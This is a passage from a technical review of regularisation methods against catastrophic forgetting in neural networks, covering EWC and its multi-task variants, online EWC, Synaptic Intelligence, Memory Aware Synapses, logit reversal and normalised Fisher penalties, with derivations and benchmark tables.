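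The same idea may explain why EWC often needs a λ far above its Bayesian value. Kao and colleagues trained a recurrent network using Adam and the Kronecker penalty, which failed catastrophically at $\lambda=1$ but performed well with λ between 100 and 1,000. With a large λ, the gradients that Adam averages come mostly from the penalty, so its rescaling of the steps resembles multiplication by $\Lambda^{-1}$. To test this, they raised λ only in the calculation of Adam's rescaling and kept it at 1 in the gradient itself. This restored the performance.

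De Haan and colleagues aim for a similar update without storing a full matrix. They turn the EWC penalty into a signal for each unit, which multiplies the input, the importance and the displacement from the anchor for each incoming weight and sums the products. The signal is zero if the current input does not use the weights that have moved. A second signal pushes the units' activities towards a low loss on the new task, and the network settles into a state that balances the two signals. Training then changes the weights so that the second signal can be smaller next time.

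They show that, for small learning rates and weights near the anchor, the resulting update is approximately $-\eta\tilde F_A^{-1}\nabla L_B$, where $\tilde F_A$ is an implicit version of the old task's Fisher that includes interactions between weights. They report better results than existing penalties on standard benchmarks without replay. But the network computes $\tilde F_A$ while processing the new task's inputs, so it depends on them and can differ from the Fisher on the old data. The derivation also linearises the network around the anchor, so it does not remove the distance error.

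## Three or more tasks: where to anchor the penalty

With two tasks, EWC approximates one old loss and centres its penalty on one anchor, the weights at the end of task A. When a third task arrives, the weights at the end of task B are a compromise between A and B, and it is less clear where to centre the penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both earlier solutions. While the network learns task C, it minimises

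$$L_C(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\left[F_{A,i}\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2+F_{B,i}\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i}\right)^2\right],$$

and every further task adds another term. They point out that the terms can also be merged, since a sum of quadratics is itself a quadratic. The merged penalty has the summed importances as its stiffness and the importance-weighted average of the anchors as its centre, so the storage need not grow with the number of tasks.

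### Applying the Laplace approximation again

Huszár derived the penalty for a third task by repeating the steps that had produced the first one. By Bayes' rule, the learner should now minimise $N_CL_C(\theta)-\log p(\theta|\mathcal D_A,\mathcal D_B)$. The exact posterior is out of reach because A's data are gone. What remains is the objective that the network minimised while learning B,

$$N_BL_B(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\tau\right)\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2,$$

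where $\lambda_A$ stands in for the sample size and $\tau$ is the precision of the prior. Huszár expands this whole expression around its own minimum, $\theta_B^*$. The first-order term is zero there. The penalty has the same curvature everywhere, $\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\tau$, and the loss on B contributes about $\lambda_BF_{B,i}$. The objective for task C is therefore

$$N_CL_C(\theta)+\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\lambda_AF_{A,i}+\lambda_BF_{B,i}+\tau\right)\left(\theta_i-\theta^*_{B,i}\right)^2.$$

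With a single penalty, the learner moves the anchor to the latest weights after each task and adds the new importances to a running total. The penalty around $\theta_B^*$ already reflects task A, because the pull towards $\theta_A^*$ helped determine $\theta_B^*$. Huszár argues that another penalty around $\theta_A^*$ counts A's data twice.

### An example with one weight

Suppose task A has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and task B has $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Both have curvature 1, and we set λ to 1. Training on A ends at $\theta=0$. Training on B with the penalty minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2$ and ends at $\theta=0.5$. The table compares the possible summaries of A and B, leaving out constants.

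| Summary of tasks A and B | Formula | Centre | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True combined loss | $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two penalties, anchored at 0 and 0.5 | $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-0.5)^2$ | 0.25 | 2 |
| One penalty, anchored at 0.5 | $(\theta-0.5)^2$ | 0.5 | 2 |

Huszár's penalty equals the true combined loss. The sum of the two separate penalties has the right curvature, but its centre is too close to A's solution, and merging them into one formula does not move the centre.

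The bias lasts. Suppose more tasks follow, each with curvature 1 and its own best value $m_t$. With one penalty per task, the weight after task $T$ is the average of all earlier end points and $m_T$, which works out to

$$\theta_T=\theta_{T-1}+\frac{m_T-m_{T-1}}{T}.$$

The first task then keeps half of the influence on the weight, no matter how many tasks follow. After ten tasks, the shares are 50% for the first, 17% for the second, 1% for the ninth and 10% for the tenth. With Huszár's single penalty, each task has 10%.

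Separate penalties can also be made correct by moving their centres. For task B, without the prior, Huszár's corrected centre is

$$\tilde\theta_B=\frac{(\lambda_AF_A+\lambda_BF_B)\,\theta_B^*-\lambda_AF_A\,\theta_A^*}{\lambda_BF_B}.$$

(The paper prints the denominator without $\lambda_B$, which is right only if $\lambda_B=1$.) In the example, the corrected centre is $(2\cdot0.5-1\cdot0)/1=1$, the minimum of B's own loss. The original penalty is centred on 0.5 as if that were B's minimum, although B's loss still has a slope of −0.5 there. The correction divides that slope by the curvature and subtracts the result from the centre. This restores the linear term that a quadratic penalty loses when its anchor is not a minimum. For a weight with almost no importance for B, the division can put the centre very far away.

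Corrected centres require storage for every task, but they let the learner return to an old dataset. The learner drops that dataset's penalty, trains on the data as if they were new, and computes a fresh penalty, as in the Laplace propagation of Eskin and colleagues. Huszár notes that this procedure applies only to the same data. The learner should keep the old penalty when it trains on new examples of an old task, because they are new evidence.

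### Does the bias matter in practice?

Huszár concedes that the bias may never show up in experiments if a search sets a separate λ for each task, because the search can give later tasks more weight. In the example, strengths of 0.2 for A's penalty and 1.8 for B's keep the total stiffness at 2 and move the centre from 0.25 to 0.45. Moving it all the way to 0.5 requires setting the strength of A's penalty to zero, which amounts to Huszár's rule. A single λ shared by all tasks, as in the Atari experiments, cannot offset a bias that depends on the order of the tasks.

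In 2018 PNAS, which had published EWC, printed Huszár's criticism as a letter, with a reply from Kirkpatrick and colleagues titled *The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*. As its title indicates, the reply defends the original penalties by their results in practice. Huszár disputes whether they correctly approximate the posterior, and a penalty can work well without doing so.

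Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), three of whom had also worked on EWC, give more detailed evidence in *Progress & Compress*. They noted that Huszár had reported no experiments and that it was unclear how moving the anchor would affect a nonlinear network. They expected performance on older tasks to drop, since nothing would hold the weights near the old solutions.

They tested this on five versions of Permuted MNIST, using a small network with two hidden layers of 30 units and no tuning. With 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, separate penalties gave higher accuracy on every task. With 10,000 steps, separate penalties made the most recent tasks harder to retain. With the single penalty, the network retained the older tasks poorly, though still better than without a penalty.

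The derivation assumes that training on B reaches the minimum of the penalised loss, which helps to explain the result for short training. As the earlier two-weight EWC example showed, a weak penalty brings the weights back towards A's solution only slowly. If training stops before they return, the single penalty is anchored at that unfinished position, and nothing pulls the weights back to A's solution during task C. The original penalties include a separate one around $\theta_A^*$ that still pulls them back, so their bias towards early tasks can partly make up for incomplete training.

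On a longer sequence, separate penalties and a single penalty did about equally well. Schwarz and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the characters of 50 alphabets from the Omniglot dataset, one alphabet after another. Average accuracy after one pass was 67.3% with separate penalties and 70.0% with the single one, a gap of about one standard error over five task orders. After five passes, it was 76.0% and 79.2%. The single penalty had an extra setting, a decay factor, so they tried 35 combinations of settings for it and 7 for the separate penalties.

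### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues call their version online EWC. After task $i$, it updates the total importance $F^*$ as

$$F^*_i=\gamma F^*_{i-1}+F_i,$$

and while the network learns task $i$, the penalty is $\tfrac12\gamma F^*_{i-1}(\theta-\theta^*_{i-1})^2$ for each weight. With the decay factor $\gamma=1$, this is Huszár's penalty without the prior. With $\gamma<1$, each task's contribution shrinks by the same factor every time a new task arrives.

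The decay factor was introduced to handle repeated tasks. If an agent returns to a game, adding that game's importances again counts it twice. The exact remedy is to remove the game's old contribution, which requires storing every contribution separately. Online EWC instead removes a small part of the total each time, so the learner only needs to know that the task has changed, not which task it is. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* develops a broader family of methods for approximating the posterior, which includes online EWC as a special case.

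Online EWC needs the same amount of storage however many tasks there are. Schwarz and colleagues counted 446,000 stored numbers for the Omniglot network with online EWC and 11.1 million with separate penalties. Merging the separate penalties would also save much of this storage, so the stronger arguments for online EWC are where it puts the anchor and how it forgets.

This forgetting is gradual and deliberate. In the one-weight model with $\gamma=0.95$, the value chosen for Omniglot, the first of ten tasks has 7.9% of the influence and the last has 12.5%. After 50 tasks, the first has 0.4% and the last has 5.4%. The newest task's share never falls below $1-\gamma$, here 5%, whereas without decay it would keep falling towards zero. Schwarz and colleagues found that when tasks return, a smaller $\gamma$ can raise overall performance, because the network can relearn what it has lost and has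 more room for each task.

They also rescale each task's Fisher before adding it to the total, so that a task does not gain protection merely because its Fisher is large. A single λ cannot correct such differences in scale between tasks. But rescaling also discards real differences in curvature. If task A has curvature 100 and task B has curvature 1, and both are scaled to 1, the total no longer approximates the combined loss.

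### How accumulated stiffness limits new learning

Without decay, each new task makes the penalty stiffer. The effect is clearest in the experiment described earlier, in which a linear network learned to match random patterns to yes-or-no answers. Studies of memory often use such patterns because they allow exact calculations. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, reproduce the derivation from the supplement to the EWC paper and apply it to the output weights of a network whose hidden layer has $M$ units.

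Each pattern $x$ has length 1 and a target $y$, and the loss is squared error. A single pattern adds an importance of about $1/M$ to every weight, so after $t$ patterns the stiffness is $t/M$. The network then minimises

$$\tfrac12(Wx-y)^2+\tfrac12\,\frac tM\,\|W-W_{\text{old}}\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $W$ gives

$$W=W_{\text{old}}+\frac{1}{1+t/M}\,\left(y-W_{\text{old}}x\right)x^\top.$$

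(The paper's version has a misprint in the term for the old weights.) The fraction in front is the share of the new pattern's error that the network corrects, which would be 1 without a penalty. Raghunathan and colleagues describe this share as falling in inverse proportion to the number of tasks, but that is accurate only when $t$ is much larger than $M$. In a network with 1,000 weights, the share is still 0.91 after 100 patterns and 0.5 after 1,000.

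The formula also determines how long old patterns last. A later pattern overlaps slightly with every earlier one, so learning it erases a little of what the weights hold. On average, EWC retains every pattern at the same strength, $M/(M+t)$, whether it came first or last. With plain gradient descent, assuming each step fits the new pattern exactly, the first pattern fades as $e^{-t/M}$. For 1,000 weights:

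| Patterns learned | EWC, strength of every pattern | Plain gradient descent, strength of the first pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The patterns also interfere with one another, which adds noise to the network's answers. With EWC, the signal-to-noise ratio is about $\sqrt{M/t}$ for every pattern. It stays above 1 until the number of patterns $t$ comes close to $M$, then drops below 1 for all of them at about the same time. Plain gradient descent loses old patterns sooner but always keeps the most recent ones, about 350 in a network with 1,000 weights. This explains why, in the original experiment, EWC retained more patterns than gradient descent near capacity and fewer far beyond it.

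A decay factor prevents this collapse only if it is matched to the network's capacity. In the same model with $\gamma=0.95$, the stiffness never exceeds about 0.02, and the network behaves almost like plain gradient descent. The network would need a $\gamma$ within about $1/M$ of 1 to use most of its capacity.

Real tasks can share weights, so they need not use up capacity as random patterns do. The evidence from Atari games is less clear than the theory. Schwarz and colleagues measured how well a network learned a new game after training on one to five others. The network reached 50% to 55% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone when each earlier game had its own penalty, 49% to 57% with online EWC, and 98% to 125% with no penalty. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the low scores to accumulated penalties. But the scores were just as low after one earlier game as after five,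 which suggests that the penalty was already too strong after the first game.

Schwarz and colleagues avoid the conflict by learning each task in a second network that has no penalty and can reuse features of the main one. They then train the main network to reproduce the second network's predictions, while online EWC protects the older skills. On the Atari games, the second network reached 125% to 129% of the single-game score when they reset it before each game. On Omniglot, the main network reached 82.8% after five passes, compared with 79.2% for online EWC alone.

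Raghunathan and colleagues instead add units when a layer seems full. New units start with zero importance and zero outgoing weights, so they leave the network's function unchanged and are free to learn. Over 50 versions of Permuted MNIST, a network that grew from two hidden layers of 32 units reached an average accuracy of only about 48%, but this was higher than that of a fixed network of about the same final size. The penalty uses a running average of the importances, which doesn't grow with the number of tasks, whereas the derivation uses a sum, which does. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the formula.

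## Other measures of a weight's importance

EWC measures a weight's importance by the curvature of the old loss at the end of training. Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses, two methods from 2017, keep the quadratic penalty but measure importance differently. Neither was designed to estimate the Fisher, but their importance values resemble its square root.

### Credit for lowering the loss

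Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, divide the fall in the training loss among the weights. If training step $t$ moves weight $i$ by $\Delta_i(t)$, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over all weights, of slope times movement. A weight's credit is its own part of that sum, added up over the whole task with the sign reversed:

$$\omega_i=-\sum_t\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(t)\,\Delta_i(t).$$

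With exact gradients and very small steps, the credits of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) converts credit into importance by dividing by the square of $D_i$, the distance between the weight's values at the start and end of the task:

$$\Omega_i=\frac{\omega_i}{D_i^2+\xi}.$$

The small constant $\xi$ keeps the ratio finite for weights that hardly moved. The penalty on the next task is $\lambda\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$, where $\theta^*$ is the anchor.

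Dividing $\omega_i$ by $D_i^2$ makes the penalty a quadratic that has its minimum at the anchor and rises by $\omega_i$ over the distance $D_i$. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 10 and the weight starts 0.5 from the minimum. Training lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\cdot10\cdot0.5^2=1.25$, and dividing by $0.5^2$ gives an importance of 5. The penalty $5\delta^2$ is exactly the old loss. The same holds for any quadratic loss without interactions between weights. (The paper's formula for this case lacks a factor of ½.) With interactions, the equality holds only on average over random starting points, or when the loss curves in a single direction.

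If the loss is not quadratic, SI's quadratic penalty matches the drop in loss credited to the weight during training instead of the curvature at the minimum. SI accumulates this credit during training, so it needs no separate pass through the data. Its accuracy on ten versions of Permuted MNIST was comparable to the published figures for EWC.

Zenke and colleagues warn that gradients from mini-batches, the small random samples used for each training step, make the credits too large. They compensate with a smaller λ. The value of λ would be 1 if the credits were exact, and they used 0.1 in most experiments.

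### Sensitivity of the outputs

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measure how much the network's outputs change when a weight changes. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) adds up the squares of all the outputs for an input, takes the derivative with respect to each weight, and averages its absolute value over the inputs:

$$\Omega_i=\frac1N\sum_n\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\|f(x_n,\theta)\|^2\right|.$$

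The penalty has the same form as SI's. Differentiating the sum of the squared outputs takes only one gradient per input, however many outputs the network has. Differentiating each output separately gave no better protection. Accuracy on the first task fell by 0.51 points with separate outputs and by 0.50 points with the sum of squares.

MAS needs no labels, so one can compute the importance on any data the network is given in use. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight image datasets in turn. The first was a set of flower photographs, and they computed the importance for it from a single species. At the end, accuracy on that species had fallen by 2%, compared with 8% on the flowers as a whole. The network had more capacity left for later tasks, and its accuracy on the last one was 84% instead of 69%.

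They also took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on four pairs of datasets. Accuracy on the first dataset of each pair fell by an average of 9.6 points without a penalty, 1.7 with SI, 1.2 with EWC and 0.8 with MAS. Accuracy on the second dataset was about the same with all three penalties.

Aljundi and colleagues argue that measures based on the loss work poorly because the gradient of the loss is near zero at its minimum, while the gradient of the outputs is not. This objection is fair for the empirical Fisher, which shrinks as the fit improves, but weaker for the Fisher itself, which also needs no training labels and, for squared error, is the average squared derivative of the outputs.

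Unlike that average, MAS weights each output by its own size, because the derivative of the sum of squares is $2\sum_cf_c\,\partial f_c/\partial\theta_i$. This weighting is hard to justify. If a regression network correctly predicts 0 for some input, that input adds nothing to any weight's importance, however sensitive the prediction is to the weights.

### Why both resemble the square root of the Fisher

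Benzing (2022) traces both measures back to the Fisher in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*. The derivations and experiments below come from the 2020 preprint, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*.

SI uses the same mini-batch twice, once to choose the step and once to measure the slope. Let $g$ be the true slope along a weight and $g+\sigma$ the slope on a mini-batch, where the noise $\sigma$ averages to zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the step is $-(g+\sigma)$, and the true credit for it is $g(g+\sigma)$, which averages $g^2$. SI computes $(g+\sigma)^2$, which averages

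$$g^2+\mathbb E[\sigma^2].$$

If the true slope is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, SI records an average credit of 1.01 per step, although each step reduces the loss by only 0.01 on average. The excess is the variance of the gradient noise. At a minimum of the loss, this variance equals the expected squared batch gradient, one of the estimators in the section on computing the Fisher.

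The square root comes from the optimiser. Zenke and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each step by $\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is the running average of squared gradients that Li and colleagues recycle as a Fisher estimate. When noise dominates, the credit for a step is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{(g+\sigma)^2}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

If one weight's gradients are twice as large as another's, its numerator is four times as large and its denominator twice as large, so its credit is twice as large. Benzing concludes that the sum over training is approximately proportional to $\sqrt{v_T}$, the square root of the running average at the last step. On Permuted MNIST, the division by $D_i^2$ has almost no effect on this result, because the constant $\xi=0.1$ is much larger than $D_i^2$ for most weights.

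With plain gradient descent in place of Adam, the same reasoning gives a sum of squared gradients without the root, weighted by the learning rate at each step. If the learning rate decays, early gradients count most, although they were computed at weights far from the anchor. The importance SI assigns to a weight therefore depends on the optimizer and learning-rate schedule as well as on the task.

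For MAS, Benzing takes the outputs to be the predicted probabilities. If one label has nearly all the probability, its term dominates the sum of squares, and the absolute value of the sum's derivative is close to twice the absolute score for that label. MAS is therefore roughly proportional to the average absolute score, $\mathbb E|s_i|$, while the Fisher is the average squared score. If the scores of every weight have distributions of the same shape, such as a normal distribution centred near zero, the average absolute score is a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{F_{ii}}$.

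Benzing wrongly assumes in this argument that the most likely label also dominates $\mathbb E|s_i|$. The scores average to zero under the model, so the other labels together contribute at least as much as the most likely one. With two classes the contributions are equal, and the error is a harmless factor of 2.

The measured correlation between MAS and $\sqrt{F_{ii}}$ across weights was about 0.9 on Permuted MNIST and close to 1 on a harder benchmark of colour photographs. The two measures therefore vary similarly from one weight to another, but they respond differently to the model's confidence. For a two-class model that gives one answer probability $p$, the derivative of the sum of squared probabilities with respect to the logit is $2p(1-p)(2p-1)$. When $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, this derivative and the Fisher both fall about tenfold, while the square root of the Fisher falls only about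 threefold.

Taking the square root narrows the differences between weights. If two weights have Fisher entries of 100 and 1, EWC penalizes a change in the first 100 times as much as an equal change in the second, while a penalty with $\sqrt F$ does so 10 times as much. The root also makes the penalty depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function the same, and it does not affect EWC's penalty for a given change in that function. With $\sqrt F$, the penalty doubles if the change is made through the incoming weights and halves if it is made through the outgoing ones. Benzing knows of no theoretical justification for the root in this setting.

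### Testing the explanation for SI

Benzing built two variants of SI to test whether it works because of the credit it assigns to weights or because of the bias in its estimate. The unbiased variant takes the gradient from a second, independent mini-batch, so the noise in the gradient is no longer correlated with the noise in the step. The bias-only variant multiplies the step by the difference between the two mini-batch gradients. That difference is pure noise, so by SI's original reasoning the result should be useless as a measure of importance.

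Summed over all weights, the bias was five to six times larger than the unbiased part. The unbiased credits came much closer to the actual decrease in the loss.

The accuracy test used ten versions of Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR, which consists of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 followed by five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100. Each Split CIFAR task has its own output layer. Benzing tuned the penalty strength separately for each method and repeated the final runs three times on Permuted MNIST and ten times on Split CIFAR. EWC used the Fisher with model labels, computed exactly over all classes on 1,000 or 500 training images. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks in per cent. Standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3.

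| Importance | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI, original | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| $\sqrt{v_T}$ from Adam | 97.3 | 74.1 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Removing the bias from SI lowered accuracy on Split CIFAR by 1.9 points, while keeping only the bias raised it by 0.7. SI's performance in these experiments therefore comes from gradient noise. The test is weaker evidence about whether credit itself is a useful measure of importance, because the unbiased variant multiplies two independent noisy quantities and may be too imprecise for individual weights even when the total is right. An exact calculation of each weight's credit might do better.

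The remaining rows differ little. The square root of the Fisher scored 0.4 points higher than the Fisher, which is within the noise, so there is no good evidence that taking the root helps or hurts. Measuring importance at all matters more than the choice between these two. On Permuted MNIST, a penalty that treats all weights alike reached 88%, and one based on the size of each weight stayed below 95%.

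Benzing's account and SI's original motivation also predict different effects from larger mini-batches, which have less noise and so make the credits more accurate. SI's performance should improve or at least hold steady if it depends on accurate credits, but get worse if it depends on the noise. With mini-batches of 2,048 examples instead of 256, SI's accuracy on Split CIFAR fell from 74.4% to 70.0%, while a method based on Adam's squared gradients stayed at 74.4%.

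That second method, Second-Order Synapses, needed a correction to keep its accuracy with large batches. As shown earlier, a squared batch gradient includes the squared mean gradient, which does not shrink as the batch grows. Benzing removed this term by squaring the difference between the gradients of two independent mini-batches, which leaves only the noise.

### Examples the model has learned with confidence

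All the measures based on the score give little weight to examples that the model classifies with near certainty. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the logit of that class exceeds the other by $z\approx4.6$. The Fisher information about $z$ is $0.99\cdot0.01=0.0099$, and the empirical Fisher is $0.01^2=0.0001$.

The empirical Fisher is too small because it leaves out the unlikely label, whereas the Fisher is small because the loss is flat at this point. The second derivative with respect to $z$ is also 0.0099, so a better estimate of the Hessian would not change the answer. The example contradicts the claim in Benzing's preprint that the empirical Fisher approximates the Fisher well for models that classify most training images correctly and confidently.

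However, a flat quadratic approximation misses the steep rise in loss beyond the decision boundary. The loss on the example is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which stays near zero while $z$ is large and climbs almost linearly once $z$ is negative. The table shows the example as later training lowers $z$. The last column gives the penalty from an exact calculation of SI's credit, assuming that $z$ is the only weight and that earlier training raised it from 0.

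| New probability of the correct class | True rise in loss | Fisher penalty | Empirical Fisher penalty | Exact SI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 2.7 |

The Fisher penalty is nearly seven times too small at the decision boundary and 11 times too small when the model has become confidently wrong. EWC also leaves out the loss's small remaining slope, but including it would raise the second figure in that column only from 0.10 to 0.15.

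More training makes the problem worse. At a probability of 0.999 the Fisher is 0.001, and the penalty for reaching the boundary drops to 0.024, although the loss there is still 0.69. The boundary is further away when the model is more confident, which offsets part of the drop in the Fisher. But the Fisher falls exponentially in $z$ while the squared distance grows only as $z^2$, so the penalty goes to zero as confidence grows.

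The examples the model is uncertain about largely determine which weights count as important. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on 900 examples and 0.7 on the other 100, and that all the examples are equally sensitive to the weights. The 100 uncertain examples contribute 96% of the Fisher information, so a weight that matters only for the other 900 gets almost no protection. Raising λ doesn't correct this imbalance, because it multiplies the penalty on every weight by the same factor.

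Even an accurate estimate of the curvature can thus be a poor guide to which weights need protection, because the Hessian describes how the old loss changes for small moves, and a second task may cause large ones. SI's idea of measuring how much the loss fell as a weight moved addresses this weakness, since the exact penalty in the table matches the true rise in loss at the boundary. But in Benzing's experiments, the variant that tried to estimate this fall did worst.

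### Reversing the logits

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Xuan Liu and Xiaobin Chang propose a one-line change to EWC. They define EWC's importance with training labels, so their analysis concerns the empirical Fisher. For a last-layer weight that leads to class $c$, one example contributes $(p_c-y_c)^2$ times the square of the weight's input activation, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the model is confident and correct, $(p_c-y_c)^2$ is close to zero for every class.

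Their remedy, logit reversal, changes the sign of every logit before computing the loss, and only while measuring importance. The probabilities become

$$\tilde p_c=\frac{e^{-z_c}}{\sum_je^{-z_j}},$$

and the factor becomes $(y_c-\tilde p_c)^2$. A model that was sure of the correct class now appears sure that it is wrong, and the gradient is large.

With two classes, the reversal makes the factor for the correct class $p^2$, which is the squared gradient that the original model would produce if the label were flipped. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.98. The method therefore measures how steep the loss is on the far side of the decision boundary, which the curvature at the solution does not show. It no longer estimates the Hessian, and it gives almost no weight to examples that the model gets confidently wrong.

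With more classes, part of the justification fails. Liu and Chang say that the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes stay small, so the correct class dominates the importance. But reversed probabilities sum to one, so if the correct class gets almost none, the wrong classes share the rest, and the class with the lowest logit gets the most. With logits of 5, 0 and −3, where the first class is correct, the reversed probabilities are 0.0003, 0.047 and 0.95. The importance factors are then about 1.0 for the correct class, 0.002 for the second and 0.91 for the third, even though the model gives the third class almost no probability.

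When many wrong classes have similar logits, each gets a small share and the claim is closer to the truth. In the paper's measurement on photographs from one class, the last-layer importances summed to 41.4 for the correct class and to between 2.5 and 11.1 for each of four others. Under ordinary EWC, the total for the correct class was 0.22.

Liu and Chang also criticize MAS. When MAS is computed from logits, it gives high importance to weights behind a large negative logit, which they call redundant protection because such a logit hardly affects the probabilities. This contradicts the principle behind their criticism of EWC, which they fault for ignoring weights that have little effect on the current probabilities. The protection isn't necessarily redundant either, because a very negative logit can rise far enough to spoil the prediction. With two classes, raising the wrong logit does the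 same damage as lowering the right one.

Liu and Chang tested the method on image classification where new classes arrive in steps and the network keeps no old images but has to choose among all the classes seen so far. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For the "large start" columns, the network learned half the classes first and the rest in ten steps. For the "equal" columns, it learned them in ten equal groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last step, averaged over three runs.

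| Method | CIFAR-100, large start | CIFAR-100, equal | ImageNet subset, large start | ImageNet subset, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Online EWC | 26.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| SI | 11.3 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| MAS | 29.1 | 23.4 | 13.7 | 24.4 |
| Logit reversal | 44.9 | 29.4 | 58.9 | 35.0 |

The gains are large, but Liu and Chang compared their method with PyCIL's version of EWC, which replaces the Fisher with squared batch gradients that can be several orders of magnitude smaller. They show a search over λ, from 1,000 to 50,000, only for their own method. Because EWC's importances were nearly 200 times smaller for the class they measured, it would need a far larger λ to have a comparable effect.

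The reversal also changes the effect of squaring a batch gradient, because the reversed loss is not at a minimum. The gradients of different examples need not cancel, so the square of their average can dominate the result. The reported importance therefore reflects both the change in weighting and which weights have gradients of the same sign across all examples.

In a separate test, a pretrained vision-language model learned four tasks in sequence, each combining images with questions or statements. Average accuracy at the end was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with logit reversal. Accuracy on the last task was nearly the same, at 59.3% and 59.4%, so logit reversal reduced forgetting without making the network worse at learning new tasks.

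### Normalising each example

The empirical Fisher protects the loss on each old example only to first order, which does little for examples the model already fits well. Wiest therefore protects the outputs instead.

Let $r_n$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to the outputs, and $J_n$ the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights.

1. A small displacement $\delta$ of the weights moves the outputs by about $J_n\delta$.
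2. Some output movements leave the loss unchanged. To first order, these are the movements perpendicular to $r_n$.
3. The rest of the movement has length $|r_n^\top J_n\delta|/\|r_n\|$, the distance by which the outputs leave the set of points with the same loss.
4. The penalty averages the square of this distance over the old examples.

The resulting matrix, with a small damping constant $\tau$ to avoid dividing by zero, is

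$$\frac1N\sum_n\frac{J_n^\top r_nr_n^\top J_n}{\|r_n\|^2+\tau}.$$

Without the denominator, this is the empirical Fisher. Wu and colleagues introduced the same normalisation in 2024 to approximate natural gradient descent. Wiest calls the penalty improved EWC.

For regression with one output and $\tau=0$, the factors $r_n^2$ in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving the average of $J_n^\top J_n$, which is the Fisher for squared error with unit noise variance. The normalisation therefore corrects the curvature given by the empirical Fisher. For classification, it instead gives confident examples more weight than the Fisher does.

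The table compares the methods for the two-class model, with the logit difference $z$ as the network's only output. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the squared derivative of $z$ with respect to a weight.

| Matrix | $p=0.01$ (confidently wrong) | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.99$ | $p=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 0.0099 | 0.001 |
| Empirical Fisher, $(1-p)^2$ | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
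| Logit reversal, $p^2$ | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Normalised, no damping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every example contributes equally to the normalised penalty, so a few mislabelled examples cannot dominate it. In the label-flipping experiment described earlier, the flipped examples' share of the trace fell from 78% to 5%.

This reasoning also has a weakness, since the penalty measures how far the outputs move but ignores the direction along $r_n$. It penalizes raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 about as much as lowering it to 0.91, though only the second change harms performance on the old task.

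Damping also brings back part of the original problem. Wiest sets $\tau$ to 1% of the median of $\|r_n\|^2$ over the old examples. If the median example has a probability of 0.99, one at 0.999 gets half of the full weight and one at 0.9999 gets 1%. Very strong damping makes the matrix proportional to the empirical Fisher. In a single validation run on images, damping 100 times stronger than the default raised accuracy by 2.6 points, so removing the weighting completely may not be best.

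Wiest's main test used the ImageNet-R sequence described earlier. Wiest trained only small additions to the frozen pretrained model, estimated importance from 128 images per task, and tried five values of λ. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 28.1 |
| MAS | none | 46.0 |
| EWC | training labels (empirical Fisher) | 64.2 |
| EWC | one sampled label (model Fisher) | 64.8 |
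| Normalised | training labels | 66.2 |
| All tasks together | – | 82.0 |

The normalised penalty scored 2.00 points higher than EWC with the empirical Fisher (95% interval 0.93 to 3.07). It scored about 1.4 points higher than EWC with the model Fisher, but Wiest reports no interval for this gain. The model Fisher estimate in this test was also noisy, because it used one sampled label for each of only 128 images.

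For the normalised penalty and both versions of EWC, $\lambda=1$, the largest of the five values tried, performed best in validation. All three might improve with a stronger penalty, and the gaps between them could change.

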